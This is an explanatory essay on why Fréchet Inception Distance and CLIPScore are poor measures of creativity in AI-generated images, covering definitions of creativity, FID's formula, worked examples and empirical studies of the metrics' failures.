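# Limits of FID and CLIPScore as measures of creativity in generated images

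## What creativity means for an image, and what the two scores were made for

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and CLIPScore are automatic scores for AI-generated images. FID measures how far a large set of generated images is from a set of existing images, usually photographs, and researchers treat a lower score as better. CLIPScore measures how well one image matches one piece of text, and a higher score is better. Papers that present a new image generator often report both scores to compare it with other generators.

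Neither FID nor CLIPScore was designed to measure creativity. That matters little when the goal is to imitate photographs, but illustrators and designers also use image generators to get pictures they haven't seen before, and for that purpose a ranking by either score could mislead. Critics also argue that the scores favour typical, literal images over creative ones. Whether they are right depends partly on what "creative" means.

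### New, valuable and perhaps surprising

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. This definition is so common that psychologists call it the standard one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The value requirement excludes things that are new but worthless. An image made of randomly coloured pixels is almost certainly new, but hardly anyone would call it creative. Kant had a similar worry when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense".

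Value is the harder half to define. Psychologists have defined it as usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task. Some philosophers doubt that creativity requires value, and their usual counterexample is an instrument of torture, which can be inventive without being good. The philosopher Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing only has to be good of its kind. His view suits images well, since a horror poster may be valuable because it is unpleasant to look at. Value here will therefore mean the worth of an image for its purpose or its audience.

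Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise as a requirement, defining creative ideas and artefacts as "new, surprising, and valuable". Her definition has been especially influential among people who study creativity in computers. Surprise, in the sense of a violated expectation, is different from novelty. A photograph someone took this morning of a golden retriever on a lawn is a new image, but it surprises no one because it is so typical, meaning close to what is common among pictures of dogs. Boden also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether something is creative rather than how creative it is and in which ways. If she is right, any single score, even one much better than FID, will leave something out.

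Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is psychologically creative, even though Shakespeare had it first. For an image generator, the nearest equivalent of "new to the maker" is probably "absent from the training images". Historical novelty would require that nobody anywhere has made such a picture, which no one can check because no one can search every picture ever made. In practice, then, calling an image novel means that it is new relative to the particular collection it was compared with.

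### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar things together in an unfamiliar way, as a collage does. Her example is cartoons of Ken Livingstone, then a well-known London politician, with the crest and tail of a newt. The combination is surprising because it is statistically improbable, but she insists that improbability isn't enough. The ideas also need an intelligible link, without which combining them is random. The cartoons work because Livingstone was famously fond of newts.

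Exploratory creativity happens inside an existing style, which she calls a conceptual space. When a street caricaturist finds a better way to catch the hint of a smile, the surprise is that the style always allowed it. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can make things that were previously impossible. Schoenberg did this in music when he dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. The Cubists seem to have done something similar in painting when they abandoned the single viewpoint.

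The boundary between exploring and transforming isn't sharp. Boden (2009) concedes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that weren't possible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also points out that even celebrated artists mostly explore. It would therefore be unfair to fault a score merely for failing to identify a new movement as transformative as Cubism. A score has a more everyday problem if it can't distinguish a combination that has a point from one that doesn't, or a fresh caricature from a stale one.

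### One image, a set of images, or the model

People apply the word "creative" to persons, processes and products. With image generators, the product can be a single image or a set of images, and for a set you can ask whether the images differ from each other or repeat the same picture. You can also ask whether the model is creative, meaning either the images it tends to produce or how it produces them. Whether its process can be creative is contentious. Some philosophers hold that only an agent can make something creative, so they don't count a snowflake as creative even if it is unique and beautiful.

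The two scores apply to different items on this list. FID applies only to a set of images, since it compares one set with another. CLIPScore applies to each image, and researchers then average it over many images to score the model.

Novelty and variety are different properties, though they are easily confused. Suppose a generator is asked for a hundred pictures of a chair and returns a hundred nearly identical pictures of a chair woven from frozen smoke, a design that appears in no existing collection. Each picture is novel, but the set has almost no variety. Suppose another generator returns a kitchen chair, a deckchair, an office chair and so on, all of which could have come from a furniture catalogue. That set has plenty of variety but no novelty.

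Image researchers use these distinctions, though their lists sometimes differ. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) chose novelty, surprise and arousal (emotional activity) as the dimensions that best apply to images. They name value as a dimension in the earlier literature but leave it out of their own model.

### Asking people: the Consensual Assessment Technique

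The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the social psychologist Teresa Amabile began to develop in the late 1970s, lets psychologists measure creativity without settling its definition. Her working definition is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people familiar with that kind of product, so artists might judge collages and poets might judge poems.

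*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. The researcher collects works that people made in response to the same open-ended task and gives them to judges who know the field. The researcher doesn't train the judges, give them criteria or let them confer. The judges rate the works relative to each other, because ordinary participants' collages would all get very low ratings if compared with the greatest works in the field. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. If the task hasn't been used with the technique before, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether their creativity ratings measure something different from these qualities. The researcher then calculates how far the judges agreed.

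Agreement among judges is usually considered acceptable at .70 or above, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports that in Amabile's 1982 study of children's collages, the art teachers reached .88 and the psychologists .73. It also describes a later study of more than 200 poems, in which 106 college students agreed with each other more than ten expert poets did (.94 against .83). But the statistic depends on the number of judges, and when the researchers cut the student panel to ten, its agreement fell to .53.

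Psychologists often call the technique the "gold standard" of creativity assessment, and it is the most sensible benchmark for an automatic score. But Hennessey and colleagues accept that all such judgments depend on their time and place. Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, so a panel of his contemporaries might well have consistently rated his work as unremarkable. Experts are also scarce, busy and expensive, which makes a panel impractical for a researcher comparing twenty versions of a generator, with 30,000 images from each.

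### Generators, embeddings and reference sets

Most of the generators in this literature are text-to-image diffusion models. Developers add random noise to images and train a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates what part of it to remove, removes a little, and repeats. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, ran one such model for 20 steps and another for up to 250. The text prompt steers the estimates toward a picture of what it describes. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

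FID and CLIPScore compare embeddings rather than pixels, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. Things the network has learned to treat as alike get similar lists. FID uses embeddings from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. CLIPScore uses CLIP, which has one part for images and another for text. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In the version CLIPScore originally used, each embedding is 512 numbers long. Details of a picture that its embedding leaves out cannot affect either score.

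FID also needs a reference set of existing images to compare with the generated ones. For text-to-image models this is very often COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. *FisherDistill* (2026), for instance, generates images from 30,000 COCO captions and computes FID against 40,504 COCO photographs. An earlier method, which the paper uses for comparison, instead took its reference set from the images of another model, the "teacher", so a low FID meant that the generated images resembled the teacher's.

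FID can depend a good deal on the choice of reference set. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) presents a model trained on many artistic, stylised images, and argues that using COCO photographs as the reference set probably makes its FID worse. The researchers were explaining their own score, so the claim calls for some caution, but the reasoning is sound. If the reference set is made up of photographs, generating images that look like paintings increases the measured distance from it.

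### What the scores were for

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper mostly about how to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. In a GAN, a generator network makes images and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training is unstable. It can diverge, or the generator can collapse onto a few prototype images and lose the variety of the real data. Heusel and colleagues needed a way to monitor training, and the existing measure, the Inception Score, did not compare generated images with real ones.

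"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ...", which introduced FID, computed the score by comparing 50,000 generated images with the full training set. For one family of GANs, it repeated this every 1,000 small batches of training. Training stopped once the FID of the best models was no longer falling. The paper's stated goal for generative learning was a model that "produces data which matches the observed data", so an image unlike anything in the training set counted as a mistake. This was reasonable for GANs trained on collections such as celebrity faces and bedrooms, because a face generator whose output didn't look like faces had failed to learn rather than invented something.

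CLIPScore comes from a different field. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions that software writes for photographs. Earlier measures mostly checked how far a machine's caption overlapped with human-written captions, which penalised good captions that used other words. CLIPScore uses CLIP to compare the caption directly with the photograph. Hessel and colleagues called the score "reference-free" because it needs no human-written captions, which are a different kind of reference from FID's reference sets.

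In that setting, the photograph was fixed and the caption was scored. The main benchmarks for CLIPScore consisted of literal descriptions, which name the salient objects and actions in a picture. In one of them, the top mark went to a caption that "describes the image without any errors". Putting the words "A photo depicts" before each caption slightly improved the score's agreement with human ratings. Image generation researchers later reversed the setup, fixing the text and scoring the image. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes CLIPScore as a measure of how well generated images correspond to their prompts.

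Both scores are now used routinely. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) calls them "the main metrics" for text-to-image generation but argues that researchers should replace FID. Russo (2022), in *Creative Text-to-Image Generation*, had already noted that evaluation focused on whether a picture showed what its prompt referred to, and that nobody was examining whether generators could produce creative images.

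Papers were still using both scores to compare methods in late 2026. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), from October, ranks its own training method above a rival called REPA because it has an FID of 8.26 against 9.85 and a CLIP score of 0.2313 against 0.2273. Those figures are for a guidance scale of 1, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more strongly as it is raised. At a guidance scale of 2, the FIDs fall by about half, to 4.55 and 4.73, so changing this setting affected FID much more than changing the training method did. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), from November, reports both scores on the same 10,000 COCO captions, alongside newer measures of human preference and prompt-following. It still adds "A photo depicts" before every prompt when computing the CLIP score.

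FID is also still used for its original purpose. *ROAD* (2026), which trains fast one-step versions of large text-to-image models, tests its model every 500 training steps and selects the version with the lowest FID. Heusel and colleagues used FID similarly with their GANs, but people may ask a general text-to-image model for anything, while its FID is computed using 10,000 COCO photographs.

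## How FID is computed, and which departures from the reference set it penalises

To compute FID, a researcher runs every reference image and every generated image through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and takes the output of its last pooling layer, one step before classification. For each image, this output is a list of 2,048 numbers called features.

The researcher then reduces each set of images to two summaries. One is the mean, a list of 2,048 averages. The other is the covariance matrix, a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which measures how widely that feature varies across the set. The other entries record how far each pair of features rises and falls together. If m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated set, and mᵣ and Cᵣ those of the reference set, the formula that Heusel and colleagues gave is:

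FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2√(CCᵣ))

The first term takes the difference between the two averages for each feature, squares it, and adds up the 2,048 results. It is large when the generated images differ from the reference images on average. The second term compares how the two sets vary. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and √ here means a matrix square root, the matrix that gives CCᵣ when multiplied by itself. If no feature were correlated with any other, the second term would simply be the squared difference between the two standard deviations of each feature, added up over all the features. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

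FID penalises changes in the correlations between features, which can matter a good deal for creative images. Suppose one feature responded to boats and another to water, and their correlation in the reference photographs was 0.9 because boats are mostly on water. Real Inception features rarely have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. Now suppose a generator shows boats and water as often as the photographs do, but independently of each other, so that many of its boats are in deserts and living rooms. Both features have the same mean and standard deviation as in the photographs. If the standard deviations are 1, the lost correlation alone gives an FID of about 0.61. Boden would call a boat in a living room a combination of familiar ideas. Such pictures raise FID whether or not the combination has a point, if the generator makes them often enough to change the correlation.

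### Why it is a Wasserstein distance

The formula is easier to understand if you picture each set of images as a heap of sand in feature space. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the heaps is the smallest possible average of the squared distances the grains travel when you reshape one heap into the other. This distance has a simple formula if both heaps are Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, but not in general. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the formula to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet, who treated one dimension, and to later work by Dowson and Landau, who extended it to many.

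With one feature, you can derive it in a few lines. The cheapest plan keeps the images in order, so an image that lies z standard deviations above the reference mean moves to the point z standard deviations above the generated mean. The distance it travels is the difference of the means plus z times the difference of the standard deviations. Square that and average over the whole bell curve. Because z averages 0 and z² averages 1, what remains is:

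FID = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

Heusel and colleagues kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it assumes the least about everything else. But *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) reports that real Inception features aren't Gaussian. For other distributions, Wu explains, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance, so the two sets may be further apart than it indicates.

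### A worked example

Take one feature on which the reference images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Generated set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the reference set | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrower than the reference set | 0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Wider than the reference set | 0 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Every image at the reference mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A tenth of the images moved 5 units away | 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.89 |
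| Half the images at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving a tenth of the images raises the mean to 0.5, which adds 0.25. It also raises the variance from 1 to 3.25, and so the standard deviation to about 1.80, which adds 0.64. The total, 0.89, is about 22 times the penalty for the narrower set. The calculation is the same whether the distant images are brilliant or garbled.

The half-and-half set looks nothing like a bell curve, and its distance from the reference set, measured by the least movement needed to turn one into the other, is about 0.40. FID is 0 because the two sets have the same mean and standard deviation. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any reference distribution with some spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and therefore an FID of 0. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) gives an example in which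 four clusters move further and further apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, so FID remains 0. In principle, a generator that offered four extreme styles and nothing in between could score as well as one that covered the whole range.

Chen also exploited this weakness with pixels, starting with 512 images of random noise and adjusting them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real ImageNet photographs. The real photographs scored far above 0 because 512 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries. No ordinary generator would produce such a set of noise images, since Chen optimised them against the same reference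 set used to score them, but the result shows that a low FID guarantees little about any individual picture.

The same weakness can also hide unusual images. Suppose 2% of a generator's images lie 5 units from the mean, half on each side, and the other 98% have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The whole set then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the reference set, so FID is 0. The unusual images don't raise FID because the other 98% are more alike than the images in the reference set.

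### Copiers and single images

A generator that returns the reference images themselves gets a perfect FID of 0, despite producing nothing new. If the reference set is also the training set, as it was for Heusel and colleagues, a model can get that score by memorising it, as *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out. With separate reference images, copied training photographs no longer score a perfect 0, but they should still score about as well as new ones because they are real photographs of the right kind. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) compared generated images with both training and unseen images, and found that FID did not reveal memorisation that another measure detected.

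*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with prize money on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In it, 924 teams trained generators on 20,579 photographs of dogs and submitted new dog pictures. The organisers expected cheating, so they didn't rank the entries by FID alone. They measured how close each generated image was to its nearest training image. If the average distance fell below a threshold, they multiplied the entry's FID by a penalty that grew as the distance shrank. They also read the code of the top 1,000 submissions and found that the most pronounced form of cheating was copying the training set. Some contestants submitted the training photographs themselves, while others built GANs designed to memorise them.

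A generator can memorise training images without being designed to, and this can make its FID deceptively low. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) therefore uses both FID and a measure of similarity to the training images to choose among generators of embryo images.

FID is also no use for scoring a single image, because half of the formula compares spread and one image has none. If you set its covariance to zero and calculated the score anyway, an image at position x in the one-feature example would score x² + 1. With 2,048 features, the score would likewise be the squared distance from the reference mean plus a constant, so images would be ranked only by how close they were to that mean.

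You also can't use a set's FID to judge the individual images in it. If one image in 10,000 moves 5 units away from the mean in the one-feature example, FID rises by only about 0.000002, so a generator could produce one astonishing picture in every 10,000 with almost no change in its score.

### The argument that FID measures typicality

Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, call FID a "typicality" metric that favours conventional images. They add that systems with better FIDs are less likely to produce innovative results. They say this in a few sentences, on the way to presenting a generator of their own that seeks out improbable images. Spelled out, the argument seems to go like this:

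1. FID is lowest when the generated images have the same mean and covariance as the reference images.
2. The reference images are mostly conventional pictures.
3. Creative images are improbable ones, which lie far from what is common among such pictures.
4. So a generator that makes more creative images will move away from the reference set and get a worse FID.
5. So a generator with a better FID is less likely to make creative images, and researchers who choose generators by FID are selecting against creativity.

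The claim about the lowest score follows from the formula. Reference sets like COCO are conventional, but that reflects what researchers choose to use. Equating creative images with improbable ones is more contentious, because noise is improbable too. Song and Elgammal account for this by also requiring high quality and recognisable subjects.

I think most of the weight rests on the step from improbable images to a worse FID.

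Heusel and colleagues' original experiments give some evidence that FID penalises images for differing from the reference set. They took CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and replaced a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the pictures with ImageNet photographs of all sorts of subjects. FID rose each time. They listed this "contamination" as a disturbance, alongside blurring the faces, swirling them and covering them with black rectangles, although the only thing wrong with the ImageNet photographs was that they weren't pictures of celebrities. The evidence is limited because these photographs weren't especially creative and made up at least a quarter of the set.

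Song and Elgammal don't test the argument. They collected judgments of creativity from more than 600 people but report no FIDs for the images, so their results don't show whether the pictures people found creative would have scored worse. The argument's final step would need evidence about many generators, because two generators can differ in FID for reasons unrelated to creativity, such as how often they distort faces.

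### FID also penalises sets that are too typical

A generator can't get a good FID by making only typical images, because it has to match the spread of the reference set, including the unusual images at the edges. In the worked example, the set with every image at the reference mean scores 1, slightly worse than the set with a tenth of its images far away. "Representativeness" is therefore a more accurate word than "typicality" for what FID rewards.

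Chen shows the effect by applying truncation to a GAN that generates faces. Truncation keeps the GAN's random inputs close to their average, which makes the faces more average and less varied. The reference set was the same GAN's output without truncation. FID worsened from 5.97 with no truncation to 6.97 at the mildest setting and 57.89 at the strongest. Meanwhile, precision, which measures how plausible the individual images are, improved from 0.82 to 0.96. Recall, which measures how much of the reference set's range the images cover, fell from 0.75 to 0.22.

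The penalty for mild narrowing is small, however, because the formula squares the difference. With too few images, the penalty can disappear. When Chen shrank the features of 2,500 real images by 10% towards their mean, FID was 19.43, compared with 19.50 for unaltered images. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that FID rises when a generator drops one kind of image but can mislead when the loss of variety is more complicated.

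FID can also rise because a generator's pictures are too plain. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, with COCO photographs and got an FID of 14.6. One direction, which ran roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted for 24% of it, and the generated images lay towards the simple end. Along another direction, which mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. At least part of the penalty was therefore for being plainer and less varied than real photographs, the opposite of what the typicality charge implies.

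This reply refutes the claim that FID simply favours typical images, but it doesn't make FID a measure of creativity. A generator that already matches its reference set can't improve its score by adding something new, and its score will get worse if the addition changes the mean or covariance.

### What an artwork reference set would fix

Defenders of FID can also argue that critics are objecting to the choice of reference photographs, not to the formula, which doesn't require COCO. That choice does matter. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six reference sets, using prompts matched to each, and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a score that estimates people's judgments of quality. FID also improved when the reference set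 was one of two collections of faces, but it got worse with COCO and two other collections that cover many subjects. The result for the sixth set fell in between.

Lee and Pak attribute much of the difference to how tightly packed the reference images are in feature space. FID mostly followed precision for the faces, but followed recall more closely for the more varied collections. The choice of reference set therefore affects how much FID rewards precision or recall. Six collections are not many to base a general rule on, and none was a collection of paintings.

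Using artworks as the reference set would stop FID from unfairly penalising a model trained on stylised images because COCO contains photographs. Suppose a feature measures how painterly a picture looks, and that photographs average 0 and paintings average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A generator that makes convincing paintings would score 16 against the photographs and 0 against the paintings. An equal mix of the two would work less well as a reference set. It would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the generator would score about 5.5 because it makes no photographs. Even with a reference set of artworks, Inception-v3 may represent paintings poorly, since it learned its features from photographs.

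Changing the reference set doesn't make FID reward novelty. A generator that reproduced every painting in the new reference set would score 0, so copying would still get the best score. A generator that worked in a new style, with a value of 8 on the same feature, would score 16, the same as the painting generator scored against photographs. The first Cubist paintings would presumably have had a high FID against a reference set of earlier art, but a batch of incompetent paintings could have had the same score.

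Filling the reference set with works that people already consider creative would not make FID a measure of creativity. Those works were creative partly because they were unlike what came before them, and a new picture doesn't become creative by resembling them. If the reference set consisted of Picassos, a generator could get an excellent FID by producing more pictures in Picasso's style.

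## What FID responds to in practice

FID takes its features from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. These include seat belts, bow ties and several kinds of cat, but there is no category for a person or a face. The network computes its score for each category as a simple weighted sum of the features, and training rewarded only correct classification. The features therefore mostly record whatever helps to distinguish ImageNet categories.

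### Seat belts and bow ties

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, traced some of the disagreements between FID and human judgment to this training. They first measured which parts of an image affect FID most. Because FID is defined only for sets of images, they calculated the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and worked out how much a small change to each region of the added image would affect the score. For faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN2, the most influential regions were mostly outside the face. They tended to coincide with whatever object Inception-v3 had identified, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. For pictures of cats, the influential regions fell more on the animal.

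FID is a problematic way to judge portraits. A generator that invented new facial expressions might get much the same FID as one that repeated a single smile, but adding a bow tie to every portrait would probably worsen the score.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing the generator, by matching the ImageNet categories of generated images to those of real photographs. They used Inception-v3 to assign each of 50,000 real photographs to its most likely category and counted the photographs in each one. Then they sorted generated images the same way, discarding any image whose category was already full, until the two sets had the same counts. FID fell by between 8% and 11% on five collections of images, which showed faces, cats, cars, places and dogs. For faces it fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

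A drop of that size might reflect a slight improvement that nobody could see, so the researchers tried to produce a larger one. They generated 250,000 images and weighted them to make the FID of the weighted set as low as possible. Then they drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for places. Reductions of this size would normally count as a breakthrough, but the researchers could see no clear improvement in the pictures. Images with visible faults were about as common among the tenth with the largest weights as among the tenth with the smallest. When they recalculated the distance for faces with features from CLIP, which didn't learn from ImageNet's categories, it fell by only 4%.

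The same thing can happen without deliberate manipulation. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. In a comparison on faces, it had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the discriminator led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details of the training photographs, and that this lowered its FID without making the faces more convincing.

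A very high FID reliably indicates that training has failed, and when a researcher changes only one of a generator's settings, a lower FID generally goes with better-looking images. Some researchers accept these uses but trust FID least for comparing generators with different designs or training methods, which is how researchers use it when they rank each other's models.

### A test of realism with a thousand people

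In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined whether FID ranks generators by how realistic people find their images. They tested 41 generators, including GANs and diffusion models, each trained on CIFAR10 (tiny pictures in ten categories), ImageNet, a set of faces or a set of bedrooms.

Each participant judged the images of one generator. They saw one picture at a time and decided whether it was real or fake, knowing that half were real. After 40 practice pictures, they judged 100 real and 100 generated ones, learned the correct answer after each, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. At least 25 people judged each generator, and a total of 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers. The researchers scored each generator by its human error rate, the share of answers that were wrong. Guessing produces an error rate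 of about 50%, so a generator that reaches 50% makes pictures that people can't distinguish from real ones.

Stein and colleagues compared these error rates with 17 automatic metrics, including FID, several close relatives of it, and separate scores for fidelity, variety, rarity and memorisation. None of the common metrics correlated strongly with the error rates outside CIFAR10 when calculated from Inception-v3's features. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four collections and did about as well as GANs on faces, yet GANs often had the better FIDs. Some of the results were:

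| Training images | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| Bedrooms | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Bedrooms | iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |

The FIDs of Projected GAN and ADM differ by only 0.03, but the error rate for ADM is almost three times as high.

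Greater variety also improves FID, but the human test didn't measure it, so the GANs might have had low FIDs because their images were more varied. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by measuring the variety within each category. A GAN called GigaGAN matched the variety of the real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than most of them. A lack of variety in the diffusion models therefore doesn't explain why FID and the human test disagreed.

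They also considered whether people call a picture fake simply because it is unusual, which matters more for creativity. For each real picture, they compared how often people had called it fake with how rare it was, measuring rarity by how far apart images are in its part of feature space. They found no relation for ImageNet or the faces, and a weak one for CIFAR10 and the bedrooms, which they attribute to poor-quality pictures and computer-rendered scenes in the collections. That is reassuring about photographs, but I wouldn't extend it to creative images. The rarity score is undefined for pictures too far from all the others, so the analysis left out between 7% and 30% of the pictures, presumably including the strangest.

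The generators in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and none of them worked from written prompts, so the ranking of GANs and diffusion models is now out of date. The result still matters because researchers continue to compute FID with Inception-v3. It shows that FID can be a poor measure even of fidelity, which is much closer to its original purpose than creativity is.

Even if FID correlated perfectly with the human error rate, it wouldn't measure creativity. Anyone shown an image of a chair woven from frozen smoke would know it wasn't a photograph, so a generator that mainly produced such images would have a human error rate near zero, however good the images were.

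### Splitting the distance into directions

FID reduces all the differences between two sets of images to one number, which conceals what the differences are. The method that Lee and Kim used to split it into directions starts from the cheapest plan for reshaping one heap of sand into the other, which gives each grain at position x a destination T(x). Choose a direction w in feature space and measure only how far each grain travels along it. The average of the squares of those distances is the contribution of that direction to FID:

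FID(w) = average of [w · (x − T(x))]²

By Pythagoras's theorem, the contributions of 2,048 perpendicular directions add up to the total FID. Lee and Kim chose the first direction to contribute as much as possible, and each later one to contribute as much as possible of what remains.

The first direction, which runs from cluttered to simple pictures, contributed 24% of the FID of 14.6 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, or about 3.5 points. The second contributed 3.8% and the third 2.5%. If every direction contributed equally, each would account for about 0.05%.

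A direction in feature space comes without a label, so the researchers had to work out what the first one meant. They wrote descriptions of 24 pairs of opposites, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs that best fitted one description and the 10% that best fitted its opposite. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a direction for that concept. They then found the mixture of concept directions that came closest to the first direction. Simplicity of composition had the largest weight in the mixture, 0.55, and the next concept, depth of field, had a weight of only 0.12. The mixture matched the first direction fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

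The difference between the average generated image and the average photograph accounted for 85% of this direction's contribution. The generated average was about 0.69 standard deviations closer to the simple end.

The label "simplicity" is only approximate, however. The first direction is almost the same as a straight line from the average photograph to the average generated image, so it includes many other differences between the two averages. When Lee and Kim measured the simplicity direction by itself, it accounted for 10.9% of FID, less than half the first direction's share. They also repeated the analysis with DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels. The strongest direction again ran from cluttered to simple pictures and accounted for 14.0% of the distance, although the match with the concepts was weaker, at 0.41. The preference for simpler pictures is therefore unlikely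 to be an artifact of Inception-v3.

### An artist's choice of composition

FID is affected by composition, one of the main things an artist decides. A generator that habitually made sparse pictures, such as a single heron on an empty page, would get a different FID from one that habitually made crowded pictures, such as a market with two hundred people in it, even though neither kind of composition is inherently more creative.

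For Stable Diffusion, the difference between the averages along the first direction adds about 3.0 points to FID, and this contribution grows with the square of the difference. If the average generated image were twice as far towards the simple end and nothing else changed, FID would rise from 14.6 to roughly 23.5. If the difference along that direction disappeared, FID would fall to about 11.6. A developer might achieve part of that reduction by adding bystanders and furniture to the pictures, whether or not this improved them.

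The prompts were ordinary COCO captions that didn't ask for bare compositions, so Stable Diffusion apparently tends to simplify by default. Its FID penalty therefore isn't evidence that the metric was penalising creative choices. But a deliberately sparse set of pictures could get the same penalty, because FID doesn't depend on why the pictures look as they do. A designer making a series of minimalist posters should expect a high FID against COCO and can disregard it.

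Researchers don't yet know how large the penalty would be for creative images in general. Lee and Kim had no creativity ratings, so they couldn't tell where the images people consider most creative lie along this direction. If those images tend to be intricate and crowded, this part of FID might even favour them.

### When better images get a worse FID

Lee and Pak found that extra denoising steps improved Stable Diffusion's ImageReward scores but worsened its FID against COCO, and the same direction helps to explain why. Lee and Kim calculated each direction's contribution at eight settings between 15 and 50 steps. The first direction accounted for 66% of the rise in FID, as the average image moved from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations towards the simple end. The simplicity direction by itself accounted for 39%.

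These are shares of the net rise. The 440 or so strongest directions together added 1.62 times that amount, and small decreases across the other 1,600 offset the excess. So the extra steps brought the images closer to the photographs in many minor respects, but the drift towards simpler pictures outweighed this.

A researcher who used FID to choose the number of steps would have chosen fewer steps and produced images that scored worse on ImageReward. Raising the guidance scale can also worsen FID while improving ImageReward.

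Whether the drift raises or lowers FID depends on the reference set. Lee and Kim repeated the analysis with the six reference sets that Lee and Pak had used. Each time, more steps moved the average generated image in a broadly similar direction, which took it further from COCO and three other varied collections but closer to the two collections of faces. This may be because portraits usually have one subject and a plain background, so simpler pictures are more like them, but Lee and Kim didn't test this explanation. For MJHQ-30K, one of the varied collections, improvements in other directions cancelled out the drift and FID hardly changed.

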